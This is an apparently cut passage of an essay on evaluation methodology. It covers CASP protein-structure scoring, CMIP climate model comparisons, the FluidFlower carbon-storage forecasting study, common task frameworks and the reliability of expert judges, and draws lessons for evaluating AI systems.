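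*An automatic method for CASP9 free modeling structure prediction assessment* (Cong, Kinch and colleagues, 2011) reports that QCS, an automatic score, agreed with manual inspection better than GDT_TS or the other automatic scores compared. QCS had a correlation of 0.80 with the manual scores, and Kinch and colleagues found that adjusting its weights improved the correlation by only 2%.

For target T0561, QCS picked out a good prediction that GDT_TS would have missed:

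| Prediction for T0561 | GDT_TS | QCS | Key contacts between parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by GDT_TS | 39.4 | 67.4 | 1 of 3 |
| Preferred by QCS | 30.9 | 80.7 | 3 of 3 |

A correlation of 0.80 leaves about 36% of the variation in the manual scores unexplained (1 − 0.80²). It also covers the full range of quality, including many obviously bad predictions. Agreement was probably lower on the best few, which assessors most need to tell apart. The same group devised the manual scores, wrote the program and tested it on the round that had inspired it. QCS became more convincing when other assessors found it useful in later rounds.

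Automated scoring saved the CASP9 assessors considerable work, since they had about 18,000 predictions to score. They described their template-free assessment as "entirely automated", perhaps for the first time. They combined QCS with GDT_TS, a contact score and a composite of ten older measures to produce the ranking.

Blind prediction prevents contamination, but predictors can still game automatic scores. A contributor to the round table in the same slides described how predictors made helices too long, because missing part of a real helix lowered the score more than adding a false extension. They also made loose ends of the chain more compact, which improved GDT_TS without necessarily making the structure more accurate. The contributor thought this was most likely intentional, since a program with many parameters can learn such tricks in training.

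### Scores make the short list

In CASP12 (2016), the assessors used six scores to nominate candidates, as kfidelis describes. They also grouped very similar predictions to avoid looking at near-duplicates. In CASP13 (2018), Abriata and Dal Peraro began with about half of the predictions, selected by GDT_TS (*Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*). They grouped these, compared the groups on several scores and inspected the promising ones. They found GDT_TS and QCS the most informative guides.

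Using several scores helped with the target T0991-D1. One prediction had the highest GDT_TS and another had the highest QCS, but the assessors chose a third, which was best on a measure of how distorted the structure was. A short list based on scores that fail in different ways is safer than one based on a single score, because a good prediction has more chances to get onto it.

Inspection made little difference to the overall ranking of research groups. Abriata and Dal Peraro ranked the groups by combining GDT_TS and QCS, and either score alone gave the same top groups. But inspection also showed that six groups outside the top five had each produced the sole best prediction for some target. A group that is mediocre on most targets and brilliant on one will have an unremarkable average. An organiser who only wants to know which group is best could have skipped most of the inspection, but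 one who wants to know what the field can do, or which new method deserves attention, would have needed it.

Even an automatic ranking depends on human decisions. CASP converts scores into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a prediction is above or below the average for its target. kfidelis gives the example of a method that scores +1 on four targets and −4 on the fifth. Its average is 0, so it looks ordinary. CASP assessors have therefore raised very low z-scores to a minimum of either −2 or 0, which would give this method an average of 0.4 or 0.8, respectively. Both choices are defensible. A minimum of 0 suits a search for promising methods, while a user who needs reliability would want bad failures to count.

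### CAMEO leaves out the experts

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model Evaluation) tests prediction servers every week on sequences that the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, releases shortly before the structures themselves. *Data to knowledge* contrasts this fully automated assessment with CASP, where human experts carefully evaluate around 100 targets per round.

Better scores made CAMEO possible. Many proteins have two domains joined by a flexible link. If a prediction gets both domains right but the angle between them wrong, no single overlay will fit both, and the GDT_TS score will be too low. CASP deals with this by dividing proteins into domains, which takes judgment. The local distance difference test (lDDT) avoids the problem by checking the distances between nearby atoms instead of overlaying the structures. Mariani and Schwede had already used a version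 of it as assessors in CASP9.

CAMEO's advantage is that it runs often enough for developers to find out within weeks whether a change has made their server worse. But a fully automatic system can detect only the kinds of failure that someone has already written a score for. Nobody looks at the predictions, so a new method could produce impossible structures in a new way without anyone noticing.

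### After AlphaFold

The arguments for inspecting template-free predictions weakened as the predictions improved. Deep learning greatly improved accuracy in CASP13. In CASP14, in 2020, a new version of DeepMind's AlphaFold raised the best predictions above a GDT_TS of 90 at every level of difficulty, which is roughly the accuracy of experiments. Predictions that accurate have the right overall fold, so experts don't need to check for it.

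GDT_TS also became less useful. kevin_karplus (2008) had argued on the CASP forum that it was a fine measure for template-free and mediocre predictions, but too crude for scores above about 85, because it measures only the backbone. In *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13*, Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019) proposed that future rounds also assess the side chains that stick out from the backbone, and the predictors' own estimates of where they might be wrong. Programs can check both against the experimental structure.

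Expert effort moved to new problems in 2022, when CASP15 introduced trial categories for RNA, for proteins with small molecules attached, and for molecules that switch between several shapes. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes how the assessment teams tested different software and measures for these categories and recommended which to use. By CASP16, in 2024, the organisers had built the recommendations into their central system and could run all the evaluations for those categories themselves, so the assessors could concentrate on analysing the results.

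The same process produced QCS. Experts work out what matters on a new kind of problem, someone turns their practice into a score, and the experts move on. CASP did this for the trial categories in one round, or two years. The share of expert work a field needs therefore depends less on how hard its problems are than on whether anyone has found a trustworthy way to measure the answers.

### What AI evaluators can copy

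Some of CASP's arrangements would work equally well for AI. Evaluators can hide from the judges which system produced each answer, limit the number of submissions, and appoint judges who have no stake in the result. AI evaluation often falls short of that independence, as OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath showed.

CASP's targets change every round, so a higher average score may only mean that the targets were easier. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* also notes that when assessors decide how to divide a protein, they consider whether any predictor got the arrangement of its parts right. As predictors improve, the pieces tend to become larger and harder, which can hide some of the progress. As a partial solution, Kinch and colleagues compared the best predictions in CASP8 and CASP9 with those of a server that had not changed between the rounds. AI evaluators could do the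 same by running an old model on every new set of items, as long as it can still solve some of them.

CASP's supply of new targets is harder to reproduce in AI evaluation. Laboratories determine protein structures for their own reasons, and CASP only needs them to delay publication by a few weeks. Most AI tests have no similar source of problems that people produce anyway, although unsolved mathematical conjectures come close.

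The hardest of CASP's conditions to reproduce in AI evaluation is that the correct answer eventually becomes known. CASP's experts had the experimental structure, so they only had to decide which differences from it were serious. QCS also needs that structure to compute a score. An editor judging an AI system's article has no comparable reference. An evaluator can still list what good editors look for and turn the list into a rubric, as Kinch and colleagues did with T0531, but can check the rubric only against the editors' opinions. CASP's success is therefore good evidence that automatic scoring can work for AI tasks with a later outcome, such as forecasts or predictions of experimental results, but much weaker evidence that it can work for tasks like writing an article.

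## What do comparison exercises in climate and engineering modelling add?

CASP's assessors could always eventually compare a prediction with the true structure. Climate modellers have to wait decades to check their predictions, and engineers storing carbon dioxide underground need forecasts for hundreds of years. Both groups compare their models anyway, and they have learned a good deal about testing without known answers.

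### A small core that every model runs

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research groups around the world run their climate models on the same experiments and publish the output in a standard format. CMIP began in the 1990s with a few models. By its fifth phase, it had more proposed experiments than many groups could run.

Eyring, Bony and colleagues (2016), in *Overview of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project Phase 6 (CMIP6) experimental design*, describe the redesign that followed. Every model must run five experiments. Four of them form a set called the DECK:

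- the atmosphere of recent decades, with sea surface temperatures taken from observations
- a stable climate from before industrialisation
- a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide
- a rise in carbon dioxide of 1% a year

The fifth is a simulation of the climate from 1850 to the present. Everything else is voluntary. CMIP6 endorsed 21 projects, each with its own scientific questions, and groups join the ones that interest them.

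The organisers chose the DECK for continuity. It should change as little as possible between phases, and it adds little work because it consists of runs that groups do anyway while developing a model. Groups also have to repeat the compulsory runs whenever they change a model in a way that could affect its results. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule. If they run the benchmarks with one harness and the expert-judged challenge with another, the results describe two different systems, so they should rerun the benchmarks with the second harness.

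A voluntary project had to meet ten criteria. For example, about eight groups had to commit to its top-priority experiments, and at least two groups had to have already run each of those experiments, unless it was only a slight variation on an established one. The organisers also needed a plan for analysing the results. Funders could reasonably require a trial run and an analysis plan before paying for an expert-judged AI challenge, since both cost much less than a panel of experts.

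The useful division in CMIP is between a stable part that allows comparison over time and a changing part that addresses current questions. These parts don't correspond to program scoring and expert judgement, because in both parts scientists specify the experiments precisely and other scientists then interpret the output.

The seventh phase keeps the core and moves the historical simulation into the DECK. It also adds a middle tier for results needed by a certain date, a priority list called the Assessment Fast Track. The diagram *Structure of Future CMIP* (2025) shows that the fast track takes individual experiments from the separate projects. CMIP (2025) describes these experiments as tailored to the needs of policymakers and planners as well as to scientific questions.

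CMIP is also moving from separate phases towards more continuous work, according to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. Before CMIP6, some groups had complained that the phases were distorting how they developed their models. A big test held every few years encourages people to design their work around it.

### Tuning

A typical climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes roughly 100 kilometres wide. Clouds are much smaller, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas containing constants that nobody knows exactly. Modellers adjust these constants, within plausible limits, until the model matches certain observations. Hourdin and colleagues describe this tuning in *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017). A common target is the balance between the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun and the energy that leaves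 it. A model that gets this balance wrong by a few watts per square metre will drift to an unrealistic temperature, so modellers can hardly avoid tuning.

Once modellers have tuned a model to match an observation, the match is no longer good evidence that the model is right. Gaming has the same effect, although tuning isn't cheating.

Suppose two models simulate the past century. In both, greenhouse gases add 3 watts per square metre of heating, and aerosols (small particles, mostly pollution) offset some of it by reflecting sunlight. In model A, the aerosols offset 1 watt and the planet warms by 0.5°C per watt, so it warms by (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1°C. In model B, they offset 1.75 watts and the planet warms by 0.8°C per watt, which also gives (3 − 1.75) × 0.8 = 1°C. Both match the observed warming. If greenhouse heating then doubles to 6 watts and clean-air laws eliminate the aerosols, model A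 predicts 3°C of warming and model B predicts 4.8°C.

This example leaves out the slow response of the oceans, but the problem has arisen in practice. Eyring and colleagues acknowledge that earlier phases of CMIP did not carefully measure how much heating each factor caused in each model, which made it hard to explain why the models responded differently.

Hourdin and colleagues want modelling groups to document what they tuned and why. If AI developers likewise listed the benchmarks they had tracked while building a system, evaluators could give more weight to the others.

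### Models that ran too hot

Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists can estimate it for each model from the experiment with quadrupled carbon dioxide. The models' values ran from about 2.1 to 4.7°C in CMIP5 and from about 1.8 to 5.6°C in CMIP6. Some of the most sensitive CMIP6 models, which became known as the "hot models", also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded. The change in range was easy to see because both generations had run the same experiment.

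In its Sixth Assessment Report (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, used observed warming and a separate assessment of climate sensitivity to constrain models' projections of global temperature. Simply averaging the models would have given each one equal weight, however poorly it matched observations. The IPCC assessed climate sensitivity from several other lines of evidence, including the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, where "likely" means a probability of at least two in three.

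The experts here decided how much weight to give each kind of evidence, rather than grading each model's output by eye. They could do this because the kinds of evidence tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a mistake in a cloud formula doesn't change what a thermometer recorded in 1950. An AI evaluator who has only benchmark scores is in a weaker position, since ten benchmarks may all be wrong in the same way.

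### Nine forecasts of one experiment

Nobody can check a 500-year forecast of an underground carbon dioxide store. *The FluidFlower International Benchmark Study* (Flemisch, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a small laboratory version of a store, a thin glass-fronted tank called FluidFlower, almost three metres long, at the University of Bergen. The experimenters filled the tank with six kinds of sand to imitate layers of rock and faults, and saturated it with water. They then ran the same experiment five times, injecting carbon dioxide for five hours and watching where it went for the rest of a five-day period.

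Nine academic groups that work on carbon storage forecast the result. Each received the same description, with photographs of the layers, measurements of the sands and data from a preliminary flow test. For three months they worked without experimental results and without contact with each other or the experimenters. They sent questions to coordinators in Stuttgart, who passed them on anonymously if necessary. The groups then submitted their first forecasts and spent another three months discussing each other's work, still without experimental results. They recorded their final forecasts before a workshop in April 2022, where everyone first saw the forecasts and experiments side by side.

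The models predicted the general behaviour correctly, with gas collecting under the layers of fine sand and gradually dissolving, and the heavier carbonated water sinking in fingers. To compare the results numerically, Flemisch and colleagues calculated how much carbon dioxide one would have to move, and how far, to turn one map of the tank into another. The five experiments were within 50 gram-centimetres of each other, which is equivalent to moving one gram by half a metre. About half of the forecasts were within about 100 gram-centimetres of the experiments at every time checked, which Flemisch and colleagues consider a relatively good match.

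The groups still disagreed widely on quantities that matter for storage. The experimenters injected about 8.5 grams of carbon dioxide in total. For one region of the tank after three days, the groups' central estimates of mobile gas ranged from 0.5 to 2 grams, and most of their estimates of dissolved carbon dioxide fell between 1 and 4 grams. In one group's simulation, the gas rose more or less straight through the fine sand and left the tank. That group got a similar result from a second program and couldn't find out why during the study.

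Some of the disagreement came from how the problem was described. The description gave the injection rate at "standard conditions" without defining them, so three groups injected about 9.4 grams instead of 8.5. The groups also had to report how unevenly the dissolved gas was spread, but each had to work out how to calculate this measure. Their results differed so much that Flemisch and colleagues could draw no meaningful conclusion from comparing them over time.

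They also asked when this measure would first pass a certain threshold. Of the nine groups, three gave no answer and four said about four hours, although in those four groups' own simulations the measure was usually well below the threshold at the time they gave. Evidently several groups had set aside their models' results. Their judgement may have been good, because the median answer was close to the upper of two estimates from the experiment. But this was only one question, and the experimental answer was uncertain.

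### What happened after they conferred

The groups gave ranges as well as central estimates. For each range, the group thought there was a 10% chance that the true value was below it and a 10% chance that it was above, so the range should contain the true value 80% of the time. After three months of discussion, the groups' ranges for most quantities still didn't overlap.

If one group estimates 0.5 to 0.9 grams and another estimates 1.4 to 2 grams, each gives the other's range a probability of at most 10%, and at most one of the ranges can contain the true value. When this happens on many questions, some of the groups must be overconfident, and an organiser can see that before anyone does the experiment. Discussion had helped almost all the groups agree on the physics in general terms, but apparently it didn't persuade them to give much weight to each other's estimates.

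In *Experimentally assessing the uncertainty of forecasts of geological carbon storage*, Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2024) studied how confident the groups were in their forecasts. The groups' ranges were too narrow to capture the experimental results. Participants knew that their own and others' ranges were too narrow, but underestimated by how much. They needed a record of how often their past ranges had been right, because a general warning to be less confident would have told them nothing new.

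### A tighter specification did not remove the differences

*Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later exercise that tried to reduce the differences caused by interpretation. The exercise was the eleventh in a series of comparisons run by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, and one of its three problems was based on FluidFlower. The organisers supplied the governing equations and the properties of the rocks and fluids. Four likely participants tested drafts of the description, and everyone could comment on it. The organisers held two intercomparison workshops before the final deadline and another afterwards to catch mistakes in the reporting. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 contributed valid results.

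Those results still varied. Participants had filled in questionnaires about their software, grids and numerical methods, but a statistical analysis found that most of the variation came from things the questionnaires didn't record. Nordbotten and colleagues conclude that unreported human choices in setting up, running and reporting the simulations mattered at least as much as the reported computational choices.

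AI evaluation has a similar problem with harnesses and settings, which changed one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35 points. An organiser can reduce this variation by running every system in the same way. But if users will make their own choices, a buyer also needs to know how much results vary between users, and a standard setup hides that. *FlowersBench* (2026), a machine-learning dataset inspired by FluidFlower, acknowledges this limitation. It varies the geology across 244 structures but leaves out differences due to modelling and simulator choices.

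### Agreement is not accuracy

Engineers distinguish between verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the equations describe the real world well enough for the purpose. If many independent programs give the same answer to the same equations, they are probably solving them correctly. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that the equations are right.

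In FluidFlower, all nine groups forecast very similar maximum pressures at two sensors, and their averages were within 10 millibars of the experimental average. But most groups expected almost no difference between the five runs. The pressures differed considerably between runs, because atmospheric pressure in Bergen can vary by more than 50 millibars over the winter months. The groups could have looked up the typical variation, but their forecasts didn't include it.

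Taking the median of the forecasts didn't reliably help either, and without the experiment nobody would have known which median to trust. For the dissolved carbon dioxide in one region, the individual forecasts were far apart, but the median was very close to the measured amount. For the carbon dioxide that entered the top sealing layer, two groups forecast nearly the measured amount, but the median was only about half of it. The measured amounts are themselves rough, because the experimenters estimated them from photographs.

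The value of agreement between models depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a unanimous answer is wrong in about 1.5% of cases. If they always make the same errors, a unanimous answer is wrong 20% of the time, the same as the answer from a single model.

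Climate models share formulas and sometimes whole blocks of code, so they are only partly independent of each other. The same is true of language models, which are trained on much of the same text and, in some cases, on each other's output. Evaluators shouldn't treat agreement among three AI graders as three independent judgments, or assume that an answer is right because several leading systems give it.

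### Hidden data and twelve scores

Researchers who use machine learning to model physical systems have usually tested their own methods and reported their own results. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, show that this can mislead even when nobody intends to cheat. They trained the same small neural network 1,000 times to fit a simple curve, each time from a different random starting point. The networks all fitted the training data well, but when they extended the curve beyond that data, their errors ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of about 67. A researcher who published only the best run would report less than half the average error.

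In a common task framework, everyone receives the same training data and submits predictions for hidden test data, which an independent referee scores. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) built one in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* and tried out well-known methods on two chaotic systems. These were the Lorenz equations, which describe three quantities changing over time, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes a wave pattern along a line. Tiny errors grow quickly in such systems, so nobody can forecast their exact state far ahead. Wyder and colleagues therefore score short forecasts point by point, like weather forecasts, and long forecasts by their statistics, like climate forecasts.

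Each system has twelve scores, covering forecasts from clean, noisy and limited data, noise removal, and predictions for new values of a parameter in the equations. Most use the formula 100 × (1 − size of the error ÷ size of the true signal). A perfect prediction scores 100, and an error a quarter as large as the signal scores 75. Scores can't go below −100, and a method that produces no result for a task also gets −100.

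Two methods had similar averages on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system but very different strengths. Both are neural networks that process data in sequence.

| Task | Reservoir computer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Short forecast, clean data | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Long-term statistics, clean data | 88.8 | −1.9 |
| Removing strong noise | 80.7 | 79.8 |
| Short forecast, little data | −12.4 | 7.3 |
| Short forecast, little data with noise | −100.0 | 4.5 |
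| New parameter value between known ones | 32.4 | −54.1 |
| **Average of all twelve scores** | **18.9** | **15.6** |

The reservoir computer had the best average score of any method. A scientist with plenty of clean data should probably choose it, but one with a few noisy measurements should not. On the Lorenz system, a method called PyKoopman ranked tenth on average but had the best score for long-term statistics from clean data.

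Wyder and colleagues also want to prevent weak baselines, where a new method looks good only because it was compared with a poor one. They include two trivial methods, one that always predicts zero and one that always predicts the average. On Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, seven of the twelve real methods had a lower average score than predicting zero. Ranking those seven only against each other would have produced a winner without revealing this. On Lorenz, only one method did worse than predicting the average.

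These results may understate how well the methods can perform. Wyder and colleagues ran every method themselves, and a method's inventors might tune it better. They also deliberately kept the training data small, which puts large models at a disadvantage. The public competition had not started when they published. The same team, with two new co-authors, has since extended the approach to earthquake waves in *The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework* (Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

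Kutz and colleagues accept that a framework like this gives an incomplete picture of a method's merit. It can't assess mathematical rigour. A promising new idea will also often lose at first to a method that people have refined for twenty years, so someone who understands the subject has to recognise the new idea's promise.

### Where the analogy with AI fails

Most of these practices carry over fairly well to AI evaluation, including hidden test data, very simple baselines and a small set of tests that every system takes. A permanent core is harder to copy. CMIP can keep the same experiments for decades because an experiment such as quadrupling the carbon dioxide in a model has no maximum score and no answer to leak. An AI benchmark has a maximum score and answers that can leak, and FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted only fourteen months. An AI suite can keep the structure of its core but will have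 to replace the items, running old and new ones together for a while so that scores remain comparable.

AI developers also have different incentives from the groups in CMIP and FluidFlower, because they sell the systems they are testing. Those groups were mostly trying to find out why their models disagreed, and a bad forecast was embarrassing but useful.

Physical modellers also have better reasons to generalise from a small test than AI evaluators do. Flemisch and colleagues argue that their findings are relevant to real storage sites because the same physical processes operate in the test and at the sites, and they can list what changes with scale, such as the pressure and the quality of the geological data. No comparable theory connects a score on mathematics problems with the quality of a legal brief, so an evaluator who wants to know how well a system writes legal briefs has to test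 it on some.

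## How reliable and how valid is expert judgement?

An evaluator who tests a system on legal briefs needs lawyers to judge them, and two lawyers may disagree about the same brief, or agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is easier to detect than shared error, because the evaluator needs only a second set of judges.

### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judges give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when most items pass. Suppose two experts each mark the same 100 pieces of AI work as pass or fail. Both pass 91, both fail 1, and they split on the other 8, with each expert failing 4 that the other passed. They agree on 92% of the items. But each expert passed 95 of the 100, and two people passing items at random at that rate would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% where both pass, plus 0.05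 × 0.05 = 0.25% where both fail).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the judges could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the experts had agreed on 92% of the items but each had passed only half of them, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.84.

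Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is also 0.16 here, but it works with any number of judges, with missing ratings, and with scales on which 6 against 7 is a smaller disagreement than 2 against 7. According to *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), researchers usually call an alpha of 0.8 reliable and treat 0.67 as enough for tentative conclusions.

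An agreement score of 0.16 is a serious problem if the evaluator wants to find the bad items, because each expert failed five items and they agreed on only one. It need not be a problem if the evaluator only wants the system's pass rate, because both experts put it at 95%.

Raw agreement was also much higher than alpha in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). Seven biomedical experts in South Africa answered questions about 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer, with three experts per paper. They reached consensus on 92% of the multiple-choice questions (310 of 336), but alpha was only 0.34. Consensus required only two of the three experts to agree, which is guaranteed on a yes-or-no question. On a question with three equally popular options, three people choosing at random would reach it 78% of the time.

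The researchers decided that alpha misrepresented their data and designed their own measures, which do not correct for chance agreement. Their objection had some merit, because the experts directly contradicted each other on only four questions. But a reader who saw only the 92% figure would greatly overestimate how much the experts agreed.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested its reviewers by sending a random tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second. The kappas in the table are calculated from the counts in these papers.

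| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees split | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35% of them, so the real committees were closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers. If verdicts that a committee had marked as open to change are counted as agreements, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

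Committees rejected about 85% of the papers that the other committee had rejected and accepted 49% of those it had accepted. Because most papers are rejected, a committee choosing at random would have rejected 77% of the first group and accepted 23% of the second. For both groups, agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, so the gap between 85% and 49% is not evidence that experts recognise bad work better than good work.

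There is better evidence that experts struggle to pick out the best work. The 2021 committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that their agreement was just 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. Experts judging an AI challenge will therefore probably agree more when asked whether a piece of work is competent than when asked which of several good pieces is best.

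### Similar work is hard to tell apart

Some studies find no agreement among experts. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The reviewers didn't agree in their scores, in their written criticisms, or in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

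Erosheva, Martinková and Lee object in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that all of those applications were good ones that eventually won funding. Scores that can separate strong applications from weak ones may still be too imprecise to separate the strong ones from each other. They examined 72 applications to another programme, each scored by three reviewers. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications (the intraclass correlation). For a single reviewer, it was 0.37 or 0.43 across all 72, depending on how they estimated it. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, the estimates were much lower and sometimes zero.

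This is a good defence of reviewers in general, but it is little help to a funder who has to choose the best tenth of the applications. Evaluators comparing the leading AI systems have the same difficulty, because the systems' work may be very similar in quality.

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked six AI models to plan an analysis that would predict which lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Some runs had access to a package of written research procedures and tools. Two experts scored the 21 results from 1 to 7 without knowing which runs had the package. The average score was 5.50 with the package and 5.11 without it, a difference of 0.39. But the two experts' scores for the same result differed by 0.67 on average, a larger gap, and the intraclass correlation was −0.15.

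A negative value seems odd, but it can occur in a small sample when the pieces of work differ less than the judges do. The experts' disagreement was modest for a seven-point scale, yet it was larger than the effect they were supposed to detect. (Yao and colleagues work for the company that publishes the package. They describe the study as exploratory and don't claim that it proves a benefit.)

### Noisy verdicts can give a stable ranking

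Enough verdicts can produce a reliable ranking even if individual ones are unreliable. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) collected over 6,000 comparisons from 105 computer scientists, from PhD students to faculty. AI systems received the titles and abstracts of the papers cited in a real article and proposed a new research method based on them. An expert in the topic saw two anonymous proposals and chose the better one, a tie or "both bad".

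When two experts judged the same pair, they gave the same overall verdict only 57% of the time, yet alpha was about 0.61. This is probably because a tie was scored as half a win for each side, so when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner, it counted as a partial disagreement in alpha but a full one in raw agreement.

The ranking of the systems hardly depended on which experts judged them. Chen and colleagues recalculated it 200 times, each time with a random half of the experts, and the new rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the full one. With 6,000 votes on 24 systems, each system took part in about 500 comparisons, so most individual quirks cancelled out. A challenge with four projects and three judges has far less protection against such quirks. A preference that most of the judges share does not cancel out, even with 6,000 votes.

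### What raises agreement

The most dependable way to raise reliability is to average scores from more judges. If one judge has reliability r, the average score of k independent judges has reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) (the Spearman–Brown formula).

| Reliability of one judge | Average of 3 judges | Average of 10 judges | Judges needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 7 |
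| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 2 |

Real reviewers are often near the top of this table. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, so the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. They had three to five on average.

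The correlation of 0.55 between the two NeurIPS committees' scores implies a reliability of only about 0.29 for one reviewer, by the Spearman–Brown formula, which is much like the Norwegian figures. The correlation is higher because it is between averages of about three reviewers, which should agree more closely than individuals do. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after correcting for how strict each reviewer was, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55, but it suggests a higher reliability for one reviewer than the correlation does.

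The formula works only if the judges are independent, and discussion makes them less so. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) organised 42 experienced reviewers into four mock NIH panels and gave them the same pool of applications. Carnes and Pier report an alpha of 0.08 for the reviewers' individual scores. After discussion, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Members of each panel had moved towards a shared view, but that view differed from panel to panel. An organiser who sees only one panel's final scores can easily mistake agreement within that panel for reliability. It is safer to have judges record their scores before they talk, and to send some of the work to a second panel.

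Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review of ten controlled trials that found no clear evidence of an effective way to train reviewers. One possible reason is that, in their own data, only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers, such as being strict or lenient. Adjusting every reviewer's scores for these habits would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the variation depended on the application and how the individual reviewer read it.

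Specialist judges didn't agree more either. Subject specialists in the Norwegian data disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more debatable points or received harder applications. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of more and less expert reviewers agreed about equally often on whether an application deserved funding. Evaluators still need qualified judges, because unqualified ones may agree while missing the same mistake.

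Narrower questions seem more promising. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had three experts judge social-science studies carried out by AI systems. The experts answered three questions: whether the data could answer the research question, whether the method could support a claim about cause and effect, and whether the reported conclusions matched the results. Their average kappa was 0.67. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, gave two experts detailed written standards for judging AI answers about the news, and alpha was 0.69 and 0.83 on two measures of source quality. (They work for a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement.)

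These figures are much higher than those for grant applications, but the questions may not be the only reason. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the AI studies had critical failures in 72% of runs without human checks and 16% of runs with them. Their quality varied much more than that of the 25 fundable applications, which makes agreement easier. Narrow questions can also leave out what matters most, since a study could pass all three tests and still be too trivial to publish.

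### Judges can agree and be wrong

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by counting the references would agree perfectly but choose wrongly. Finding out whether good judges pick good work requires comparing their verdicts with how the work fared later.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, the reviewers' scores for the 414 accepted papers had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores did tend to collect more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which weakens any correlation. But the weak correlation among accepted papers fits the low agreement about which papers deserved special mention.

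Research on grants has produced a similar argument. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) covered more than 130,000 grants funded by the NIH and found that better peer-review scores went with more citations and patents, even after accounting for applicants' institutions and past record. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, an annotated version of the study, explains why those adjustments matter. If elite universities produce more highly cited work, a funder who looked only at the name of the university would seem to be a good judge. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants with the best scores and concluded that *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. The two findings are compatible, because reviewers can sort a wide range of proposals roughly by promise but are not much good at ranking the best of them.

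### AI ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

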